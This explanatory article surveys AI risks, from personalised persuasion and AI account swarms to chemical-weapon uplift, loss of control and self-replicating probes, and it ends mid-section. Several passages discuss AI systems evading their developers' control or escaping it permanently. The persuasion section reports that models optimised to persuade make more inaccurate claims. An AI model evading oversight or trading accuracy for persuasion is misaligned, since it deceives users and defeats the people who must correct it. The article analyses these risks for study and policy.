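# Near-term and long-range risks of AI, from personalised propaganda to self-replicating probes, and how to prioritise among them

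## What separates a near-term risk from a long-range one

The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) differ in when they arise, how well people understand them and how much damage they could do. Writers usually sort them into two groups. A near-term risk comes from systems that exist or that developers expect soon, and its harm is already visible or likely within a few years. A long-range risk depends on much more advanced AI, lies far off, or is largely speculative. People use this division to argue about which risks should get funding, attention and legislation first. The criteria for a long-range risk do not always coincide, since a speculative risk may be close and a distant one may not need better AI.

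Five cases span the range from near-term to long-range risks. In tailored persuasion, someone uses AI to write propaganda fitted to each reader. In chemical-weapon help, an AI system gives a would-be attacker knowledge or guidance that would be hard to get elsewhere. Industrial harm is damage to the environment and public health from industries that AI makes faster or larger, including the data centres that run AI. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot reliably stop or correct. Self-replicating probes are spacecraft that travel to other planetary systems and build copies of themselves from local material, with nobody close enough to intervene if the copying goes wrong.

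### How the two camps formed

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) gave the two sides their best-known names. "Futurists" want attention to go to the potential for radically transformative AI, and "presentists" to existing and near-term AI. Baum traces futurism to the field's first decades, when I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected human-level machines soon and Good warned of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. Presentism began when those machines did not arrive and most researchers turned to tools for particular jobs. In the 2010s deep learning made both kinds of concern more plausible, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the futurist view a wide audience and then a backlash.

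According to Baum, many futurists start from ethics, while presentists start from working systems. These futurists reason that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there may be far more of them. A technology that could redirect human history then outranks nearly everything else, even if the chance is small and the technology is centuries away. Presentists distrust claims that nobody can test, and some presentist researchers also feared for their respectability. Baum finds it ironic that the principle of equality that makes people object to racial bias in criminal-justice software also leads futurists to set that bias aside, since its effects may fade while those of a transformative AI might not.

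Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the perceived disconnect between the two a mistake. Policies, research directions and collaborations chosen for today's problems could change long-term outcomes, so people who worry about superhuman AI have reason to follow work on privacy and bias. People who work on privacy and bias could in turn use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. Stix and Maas, in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), proposed terms on which the two groups might cooperate on policy.

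The dispute spread beyond academic journals in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The release also called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel, but the statement did not mention them, and critics responded to the statement rather than the release.

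Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, collected the replies. The law professor Ryan Calo wanted attention on privacy, bias and environmental damage because these "are actually happening". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called existential risk a "fantasy" and suspected the signatories of trying to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. Others thought the warnings were too speculative, mere hype, or a distraction from present harms. In late June the journal *Nature* also argued in an editorial that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that people can worry about two things at once, and that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

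Calo's objection and the statement mostly address different questions. The objection is about what is happening now and is well established, while the statement was about how bad the worst outcome could be, so a person could fully accept both.

### Four dimensions under one label

Three years earlier, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) had described in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* how such arguments arise. They gathered published definitions and found some that used different criteria for near-term and long-term issues. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh characterised immediate challenges partly by their "fairly clear players and parameters", but how well people understand a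 problem need not depend on when it arises.

Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguish near-term from long-range risks along four dimensions, each a matter of degree. *Capabilities* ranges from problems caused by current AI to those caused by much more advanced systems. *Impacts* is about when society feels the effects, from immediately to very far into the future. *Certainty* ranges from well-understood problems to speculative ones. *Extremity* ranges from an interest in impacts at every scale to a priority on those that may be particularly large.

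The first two are competing interpretations of "near". The other two, certainty and extremity, work more like motives, and they conflict because pursuing the largest possible harms usually means accepting speculative questions. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, favoured certainty when he compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. The funder Open Philanthropy favoured extremity when it announced a greater interest, all else equal, in developments that would affect more people more deeply. Moral commitments influence priorities separately from both motives. Someone who thinks the worst-off come first will probably work on AI and social justice whatever she believes about superintelligence.

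Labelling risks as either near-term or long-range obscures those in between. Prunkl and Whittlestone want more study of what particular sectors might look like in five to ten years, and of AI that is well beyond today's but well short of human-level generality. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* similarly calls for attention to "mid-term" issues, which need their own methods because neither present evidence nor pure speculation is adequate for studying them.

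The other problem is misreading, and their example is a dispute from 2016. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni published "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years", which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review with "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that Etzioni's survey contained no question about threats to humanity. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Nick Bostrom had written in *Superintelligence* that an imminent breakthrough was "no part of the argument in this book". When Bostrom surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half of those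 who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

So Etzioni used evidence about dates to attack an argument that did not depend on them. Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that the two men actually differed over how important and how tractable the problem is today, where tractability means how much of a problem a given amount of extra work would remove. That is probably right, though generous to Etzioni, whose survey cannot support his headline. But the idea of a foreseeable horizon does contain an argument, which is that nobody can do useful work on machines whose design is unknown. Dafoe and Russell's complaints about the questionnaire do not refute it.

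### Catastrophic and existential harm

Two reference points for how extreme a risk is are in common use, and they are very far apart. One is catastrophic risk, which means a risk of harm on a very large scale, though each author or legislature sets its own threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53 of September 2025, sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Harm from information the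 model provides does not count if that information is publicly available in much the same form from other sources.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual wording comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Bostrom contrasts these with "endurable" risks, which do no permanent damage of this kind. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be endurable because humanity could eventually recover, although Bostrom notes that endurable does not mean acceptable. Greaves shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction alone makes a poor definition. Humanity will die out eventually, at the latest in the heat death of the universe, so the extinction worth planning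 against is one that comes too early.

People who speak of "catastrophic AI risk" may mean an event with fifty casualties or one with eight billion deaths, a difference of a factor of 160 million. A probability for one is almost no help in estimating the probability of the other.

### The five cases on the four dimensions

To place an issue on these scales, we have to take a view on what Prunkl and Whittlestone call "questions we don't necessarily have good answers to". The entries below are therefore judgements, and some will change as the technology develops.

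| Case | Capabilities needed | When impacts fall | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored persuasion | Current systems | Now and over the next few years | High that people attempt it, lower on its effect on elections | Small per reader, possibly large across an electorate |
| Chemical-weapon help | Current or somewhat better systems | The next few years | Mechanism clear, frequency unknown | Catastrophic in one attack, very unlikely to be existential |
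| Industrial harm | Current systems | Already under way | High that it occurs, low on AI's exact share | Moderate, growing with volume |
| Loss of control | Current agents for contained episodes, far stronger systems for an irreversible one | From now to many decades ahead | Falls as the imagined episode gets larger | From a local incident to existential |
| Self-replicating probes | Far beyond current systems | Centuries or longer | Very low | Possibly existential, with reach beyond Earth |

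Tailored persuasion is close to the near-term end of the range because it needs little that models cannot already do. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini lists personalised propaganda among his worries, but the example he works through is a similar one, fraudulent email written for a single victim. Carlini (2025) explains in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that a human fraudster spends hours or days researching a target, so the method is profitable only against rich people. A language model can do the research in minutes at a tiny fraction of the cost. The same savings apply to political messages. Their effect on large groups remains uncertain, which is why the entry under certainty is split.

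The labels "near-term" and "long-range" fail most clearly for help with chemical weapons. Price and Connelly count the use of language models to develop weapons of mass destruction among *near-term* threats. Carlini first puts AI-assisted bioweapons in the far part of his scale, among the dangers that "other people" reach by assuming much better models, but later lists a lone attacker with a novel virus among the practical threats of the next few years. He also cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that language models gave planners of a biological attack no advantage over the internet. That finding describes models several generations old, and any entry in the capabilities column can go out of date in the same way. The extremity entry is more stable, because a chemical agent, unlike a pathogen, does not multiply in its victims. An attack can therefore be catastrophic by California's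 threshold and still have a natural limit.

Industrial harm is certainly occurring, but its size is uncertain. An article from the Oxford Internet Institute estimated that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of cooling water a day, but added that nobody could be sure of the true total because the necessary data is not public. In a tentative chart of likelihood against impact, Sætra and Danaher rate the environmental effects of data centres as highly probable but of medium or low impact compared with a high-emitting activity such as construction. Their chart leaves out whatever other industries do faster with AI's help, so it probably understates industrial harm as defined here.

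Loss of control fits its row badly because the phrase covers two risks. It can mean that an AI agent exceeds its instructions and engineers shut it down, or that nobody can ever shut it down. Sætra and Danaher chart only the second risk, which they call "runaway AI", and give it low likelihood and very high impact. California's statute covers episodes between the two. Anyone who quotes a single probability for "loss of control" should therefore say which risk they mean.

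Self-replicating probes are the only one of the five cases at the far end of every column, so they are long-range in every sense used here. Nobody has built a machine that can mine raw rock and turn it into a complete copy of itself, computer chips included, let alone one that can do so around another star. Ng's joke about Mars fits the probes better than it fits superintelligence. Whether chemical weapons and loss of control count as long-range depends on which column is used.

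### When the harm starts, when it becomes fixed, how long it lasts

Even when "near" refers only to time, it can mean three different things. The harm may start soon. The last chance to prevent it without too great a sacrifice may come soon. Or the harm may be brief, with effects that don't reach far into the future. Prunkl and Whittlestone's impacts dimension covers the first and third meanings but leaves out the second, which matters most to anyone choosing what to work on.

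A distant harm can be more urgent than a nearer one if its remedy takes much longer. If a harm begins in *T* years and people need *R* years to find and adopt a remedy, they must start work within *T* − *R* years. They therefore have five years to start on a harm 30 years away with a 25-year remedy, but seven years to start on one eight years away with a one-year remedy.

Dafoe and Russell's reply to Etzioni relies on this kind of reasoning. They wrote that, by his logic, society should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change, since those too are mostly more than 25 years away. They had reason to think *R* was large for AI, because the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the problem of giving objectives to machines more capable than their makers in 1960, and it was still unsolved 56 years later. But the comparison with climate is weakened by the fact that climate scientists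 know what causes the harm and which actions reduce it. If nobody knows what an advanced AI will look like, some of the early work may go into remedies for a machine that no one builds, and starting earlier does not reduce *R*.

Nobody knows *T* either. Dafoe and Russell recall that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. This is a selected example, and Baum's history describes the opposite error, made by early AI researchers who thought human-level AI was close. Errors in both directions are a reason to spread one's estimate over a wide range of dates.

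Near-term risks with lasting effects complicate any scheme of this sort. Suppose a scoring system of the kind that courts and landlords already use is biased. The technology is current and the harm has started, but a refused tenancy or a longer sentence can lower a family's income, and its children may inherit the disadvantage. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices of this type could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and whether data-hungry applications are changing norms of privacy for good. Under the definitions used here, the system is a near-term risk with a long duration, though people disagree about how long its effects last. The futurist whom Baum describes can set present bias aside only by assuming that its effects fade, which is an empirical claim that people rarely test.

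The reverse case is a distant harm that is settled by an early decision. A self-replicating probe is the clearest example. After launch, a signal to it may take years to arrive, and its copies may be out of reach altogether, so its builders determine the harm at launch or earlier, when they write the instructions for copying. But an early decision makes a distant harm urgent only if the decision itself is close, and nobody is about to launch such a probe. Loss of control over AI comes closer to meeting that condition. Dafoe and Russell locate the danger in the "potential irreversibility" of deploying a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. On that view, deployment is the decisive moment, though the damage could follow much later.

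A third kind of case is the accumulative risk, a large harm that builds up through many smaller ones without a decisive moment. Sætra and Danaher mention a gradual loss of control over water and electricity as utilities come to rely on AI. No single purchase of AI by a utility decides the outcome, but each one contributes a little to it. Such a risk therefore has no second date in the scheme.

### Carlini's single spectrum

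In an essay written between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, Carlini places all the risks on one spectrum, ordered by how capable models must be before each becomes real, instead of dividing them into near-term and long-range. He thinks fraud at scale needs models hardly better than those of early 2025, mass surveillance needs slightly better ones, and mass unemployment needs quite a bit better. Still more capable systems could help individuals commit catastrophic acts, then divert energy from human needs to their own operation, and finally eliminate humanity as an obstacle. He calls this last stretch "Doom" and considers it "just another point on the same spectrum".

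He concludes that doom is strictly less likely than the other harms, because it requires more intelligence and more freedom from human oversight. He also concludes that it comes strictly later, because any world that reaches it will have been through other very bad things first. Working on the nearer risks is therefore one of the best ways to reduce the farther ones, because people can extend the policies they build for the nearer risks.

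The first conclusion holds for thresholds but not always for harms. Suppose each harm becomes possible once the highest capability that AI reaches in some period passes that harm's threshold. A higher threshold is never more likely to be crossed than a lower one. But the probability of a harm is the chance of crossing its threshold multiplied by the chance that the harm then happens, and this second chance can be greater for the harm with the higher threshold. To use invented numbers, if AI has an 80 percent chance of becoming good enough to cause mass unemployment, and governments would then prevent it four times out of five, the probability of mass unemployment is 16 percent. If AI has a 40 percent chance of becoming able to escape control for good, and safeguards would then fail half the time, the probability of escape is 20 percent. Carlini allows for this gap between capability and harm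 in his own forecast, which gives at least a 10 percent chance that unemployment in the United States passes 10 percent within five years, *absent any legislative or other societal intervention*.

The second conclusion holds only if capability is a single quantity that rises evenly. A model might acquire a chemist's skills before a call-centre manager's, and so could give useful advice on a nerve agent before AI has displaced the clerks. Carlini acknowledges other ways he may be wrong. If AI went from generally capable to superhuman in days or weeks, which he thinks unlikely, the earlier harms would give no usable warning. Even with years of warning, courts and legislatures might still be debating the first harms when the last ones arrived, a possibility he does not dismiss.

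Industrial harm is the hardest case for the spectrum, and it is not on Carlini's list of numbered threats. Its size depends on how much industrial activity there is and how much damage each unit of activity does. A data centre running a mediocre model uses as much power and water as an identical one running a brilliant model at the same load. Capability affects the harm indirectly. Better models attract more use and may let a mine or factory work faster, but they can also find savings that reduce the damage per unit. Scores on reasoning tests predict neither effect. Carlini's nearest equivalent is the scenario in which AI systems take energy that would otherwise go to people. He puts that near the far end of the spectrum, but ordinary industrial harm requires only owners who think the electricity is worth buying.

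Carlini's essay contains the material for a better account. One of his threats is that companies will give models jobs they cannot do, so that millions of small mistakes add up to a large loss. That harm comes from too little capability, and it should shrink as models become more reliable. Like mass-produced fraud, it spreads because models that cost almost nothing to run get used everywhere. Carlini names efficiency as the one factor that magnifies every threat. But efficiency and capability are separate variables. A chart with both would place persuasion and industrial harm at high volume and modest capability, and an irreversible loss of control at high capability, even if only one such system existed.

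The difference matters in practice because California's statute sets thresholds for a model's training computation and for the size of a single incident. A thousand sites could each cause a small amount of damage, using models of any quality, without meeting either threshold.

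## Personalised persuasion and propaganda

"Personalised propaganda" covers three activities that a propagandist can combine or use alone. Tailoring fits a message to what the sender knows about the recipient, such as age, party or job, as in a leaflet for pensioners. Conversation means arguing with the recipient and answering objections as they come up, which a chatbot can do even without any information about them. Mass production means publishing through many accounts that one operator controls. Carlini's point that models make research on each target almost free is about tailoring, so it matters for propaganda only as far as tailoring changes minds.

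### How much tailoring adds

Early results suggested that tailoring messages to their readers makes them more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported four studies with a total of 1,788 participants, in which personalised messages written by ChatGPT had significantly more influence than generic ones.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested personalised arguments in live debates. The 900 participants first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. A web platform paired each participant with another person or with GPT-4, drew a topic such as school uniforms, and assigned the two sides at random. The debate lasted about ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half of the conditions,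 the opponent also received the participant's survey answers, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use them. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 just before and just after the debate.

Participants had 81.2 percent higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent when the opponent was GPT-4 with their personal data than when it was a human without the data (95 percent confidence interval 26.0 to 160.7 percent). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the increase in probability is smaller than 81.2 percent. The result means that when GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. In a simpler analysis, its advantage was 0.36 points on a five-point scale. Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by an estimated 21.9 percent compared with humans, which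 could easily be chance. Humans who received the data did no better than humans who didn't.

The experiment does not establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. Only GPT-4 with data clearly beat people, but isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The 2025 article reported that difference as statistically significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) later found that they had miscalculated it, and published an *Author Correction* in September. The corrected estimate is 48.7 percent higher odds with data, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent (P = 0.07), which is compatible with a large benefit from tailoring and also with none. The finding that personalised GPT-4 beat human debaters still stands, though the humans were a weak comparison, since in every other condition debating tended to harden participants in the side they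 had been assigned.

A much larger experiment found a real but tiny benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers personalised the models' replies in three ways: putting personal information in the model's instructions, training the model on personalised conversations, and training a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. Without personalisation, the effect was 8.5 points, according to the accepted manuscript. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points across the three methods, an improvement of about 5 percent, and no single method added more than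 one point.

Message length may explain why personal data looked so much more valuable in Salvi and colleagues' experiment than in Hackenburg's. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage, so it had three to six sentences to make its case, and a hint about which argument would suit the listener was useful. A model with room for two dozen facts will probably include a relevant one without such a hint. The amount of data can't explain the difference, because Hackenburg's models had more. They received each participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and two of the three methods added nine further facts such as age and party.

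The participants' role may matter too. Salvi's participants defended an assigned side, so their messages revealed little about their own beliefs, and the survey answers gave the model new information. People who discuss their own opinions give a model information it can use as they type. Even the "unpersonalised" conversations in the larger experiment were therefore tailored in a sense, which leaves less for a profile to add. Chance could also account for much of the gap, because Salvi had 150 debates per condition and a 5 percent gain would fall well within the corrected interval. An experiment that varied both message length and personal data could separate these explanations.

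Evidence on written appeals is similarly mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two studies of donation appeals. Tailored messages raised more money than generic ones only in the second study. Messages tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both, so a propagandist with poor data would do better not to tailor at all. There is little wider evidence on personalisation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly implemented it.

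### What makes a conversation persuasive

Conversation itself has a much clearer effect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 3.6 points more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, which moved it by 6.9 points.

They also compared eight sets of instructions, most of them based on theories of persuasion. Telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values was less persuasive than that basic request, and so was deep canvassing, a technique that relies on listening and personal exchange. Across the instructions, the more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded.

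Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, by an estimated 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. Post-training, the adjustment of a model after its main training, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a scoring model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift opinion, and at every turn they sent the highest-scoring of at least twelve candidates. This lifted a small open model, which can run on a laptop, from roughly 6 points to 9, about level with OpenAI's August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Propagandists therefore don't need access to a leading company's best model.

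The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Overall, 81 percent of the models' 466,769 claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue using information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining every persuasive feature would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

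False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more convincing, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. More likely, a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones and starts making inaccurate ones. If so, a campaign designed only to persuade would spread falsehoods even if nobody asked for them.

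Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments, and offered the strongest human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. In the three experiments on political attitudes, the control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

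| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion against control, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week ahead; about 10,000 career conversations (median) | 6.9 |
| Best tenth of a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | Choice of issues and eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
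| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI systems | Instructions to argue from information | About 13 |

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Whether participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong.

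In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

The format of these contests favoured the AI. Professional canvassers usually work face to face, but here they had to type to strangers, with pasting disabled to prevent them from using AI-generated text. The contests establish that AI beats professional canvassers in typed conversation, but whether it would also do so in person is unknown.

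In an earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 10,417 participants and found chatbots about as persuasive as a human advocate on video or a real campaign advertisement. They instructed the chatbots to build rapport, show vulnerability and acknowledge emotions, which resembles the canvassing style that did poorly in Hackenburg's comparison. The chatbots also wrote only about 260 to 280 words in a typical conversation, fewer than the 2026 systems put into one reply. This result is consistent with Hackenburg's if AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it provides. Chen and colleagues also found that it made no difference whether the chatbot claimed to be human or said it was an AI, so disclosure alone may protect people very little.

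### How long the effect lasts

Most of the shift fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect still present after one month, and in Chen's first experiment 57 percent remained after five weeks. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants in the 2026 experiments again that September, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered about political issues, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. On donations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect after four and a half months.

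This does little to ease worries about a last-minute campaign, since a month is long enough for a new opinion to affect someone's vote. It is stronger evidence against the fear that one clever conversation could change someone's mind permanently.

### Swarms of AI accounts

Mass-produced messages can influence people without a long conversation. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of automated accounts repeat scripted text, and platforms can detect them because the accounts behave too much alike. Accounts in a swarm would behave less alike, which would make them harder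 to detect this way.

The operator of a swarm would set a goal, and the agents would work out which online communities exist and what each one believes. AI personas would then join those communities and take part in ordinary conversation for weeks or months. When the operator wanted to push a story, each persona would word it the way its community talks, and other personas would like the post and agree with it. The system would compare how people respond to different versions and pass the successful ones to the rest of the swarm.

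Swarms of personas persuade through the appearance of agreement. A thousand strangers who reach the same view independently provide some evidence for it, but a thousand personas run by one operator provide no more than a single source would. The persuasion experiments barely measure this effect, because they pair one participant with one arguer. Swarms could also flood a journalist or politician with abuse that looks spontaneous, or cast doubt on election officials and courts. The damage from such doubt is slower and belongs with the weakening of institutions.

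Some of these steps have happened. Schroeder and colleagues report deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and write that fabricated news outlets have begun to influence debates. They also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed mainly at software that gathers text for training language models, so that its stories may later appear in chatbots' answers. By 2026, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. Their sources include Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 and a company's own promotional case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. But Schroeder and colleagues' account of fleets of agents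 that coordinate themselves and improve their own messages is a projection, and they say the resulting harms depend on how platforms and governments behave.

Evidence that someone used AI for propaganda does not show that the propaganda worked. An AI developer can see what an operator asks its model to write, but the audience is on another company's platform, and neither company's records show whether people changed their minds. Schroeder and colleagues take their measurements of reach from an operation that predates generative AI, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

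Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign of how much the need for human labour used to limit such campaigns, a limit they say AI removes. They also note that the agency aimed partly to sow distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss. A less alarming reading is that the agency could publish easily but failed to reach people beyond a small group, and making text easier to produce doesn't obviously solve that problem.

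### From the laboratory to a population

A rough calculation shows how much depends on reach. The average change of opinion across a population is

*immediate effect × share of people who engage × share of the effect that persists*

Suppose a campaign gets one percent of an electorate to spend 15 minutes typing with an AI as persuasive as the systems of 2026. The immediate effect on those people is 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and about 14 percent of that remains some ten months later. The average opinion across the electorate has then moved by 12.9 × 0.01 × 0.14, or about 0.02 points. If 40 percent of the effect persists, roughly what the 2025 study found after a month, the average moves by 0.05 points.

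In Chen's first experiment, persuasion raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points. If the same persuasion reached one percent of an electorate of 10 million, or 100,000 people, about 13,000 would become supporters at first. If support faded at the same rate as Chen's overall measure of opinion, about 7,400 of them would remain after five weeks. That is more than the margin in some elections, but people who change their view on college fees may not change their vote, and opponents with the same tools could win many of them back.

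The three factors differ greatly in how uncertain they are. Hackenburg's average system in 2025 moved opinion by 9.4 points, and the most persuasive one imaginable would move it by 15.9, less than twice as much. Persistence after several months is less certain, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points, a factor of eight. The share of people who engage could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, a factor of one hundred, and no persuasion experiment measures it because the researchers pay people to take part. The calculation also assumes that people who would talk politics with a campaign's chatbot for free resemble those who are paid to do it.

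### Attention, and the chatbots people already use

The main objection to the alarm about AI persuasion is that a message's effect on a population depends as much on how many people see it as on how convincing it is to each person. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has instead concentrated on persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting voters to pay attention, against $100 for conventional methods, though campaigns could expand the conventional methods far more easily. The researchers concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democracies, but expected the risk to grow as more people used them.

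That expectation contains the best reply to the objection. Hundreds of millions of people now talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and social media users ask chatbots to settle public arguments. Nobody has to buy these people's attention. If 30 percent of an electorate discussed politics with a chatbot whose slant was only a tenth as effective as deliberate persuasion, the immediate shift would be 12.9 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.4 points, which is three times the immediate effect of the one-percent campaign. Both inputs are invented, but they show how a weak influence with a large audience can have more effect than a strong one with a small audience. The persistence term might also be larger, because people come back to their chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add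 to it.

The reply does change who the propagandist is, though. The companies that build chatbots gain directly from the popularity of products like ChatGPT, because they decide which positions their models will argue for, as does any government able to pressure them. An outside group with a swarm of accounts gains nothing directly, but it can try to get its stories into the training text, as the Pravda network seems to be doing. In both cases, the propaganda may be only a slightly slanted answer to a question the user chose to ask, with no fake accounts to detect and no personal profile behind it.

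## Help with making chemical weapons

Making a chemical weapon takes materials, equipment and someone able to use them, so the value of an AI system's text to an attacker depends on what else they lack. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much AI increases a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the best other tools. A chatbot provides no uplift if it only repeats a textbook the person already has.

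### The stages of an attack

An attacker has to settle on a toxic molecule, learn how to make it, make enough of it, and get it to the victims.

| Stage | What limits an attacker | Where AI could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Little, since known agents exist | Proposing new molecules |
| Explanation | Scattered, technical or unreliable information | Planning, tutoring, answering questions |
| Production | Materials, equipment, practical skill | Diagnosing failures; automated laboratories |
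| Delivery | Physical conditions and the risk of discovery | General planning help |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, asked a group of experts to examine how AI affects its work. According to their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), illicit production has been hard in the past because chemists need starting materials, special equipment, suppliers and tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from fixing failed reactions and scaling up. The experts conclude that AI planning software can now make planning faster and lower its technical barriers.

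Production is changing more slowly. In a cloud laboratory, robots carry out instructions that customers send over the internet. The OPCW experts cite a RAND count of 15 organisations that offer this service. Automated laboratories are still found mostly in advanced research, but if they spread, authorities that monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of the relevant activity. The experts therefore discuss having providers check customers' identities and screen their requests, and they recommend a list of warning signs for national authorities.

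The stages multiply:

*chance of success = design × explanation × production × delivery*

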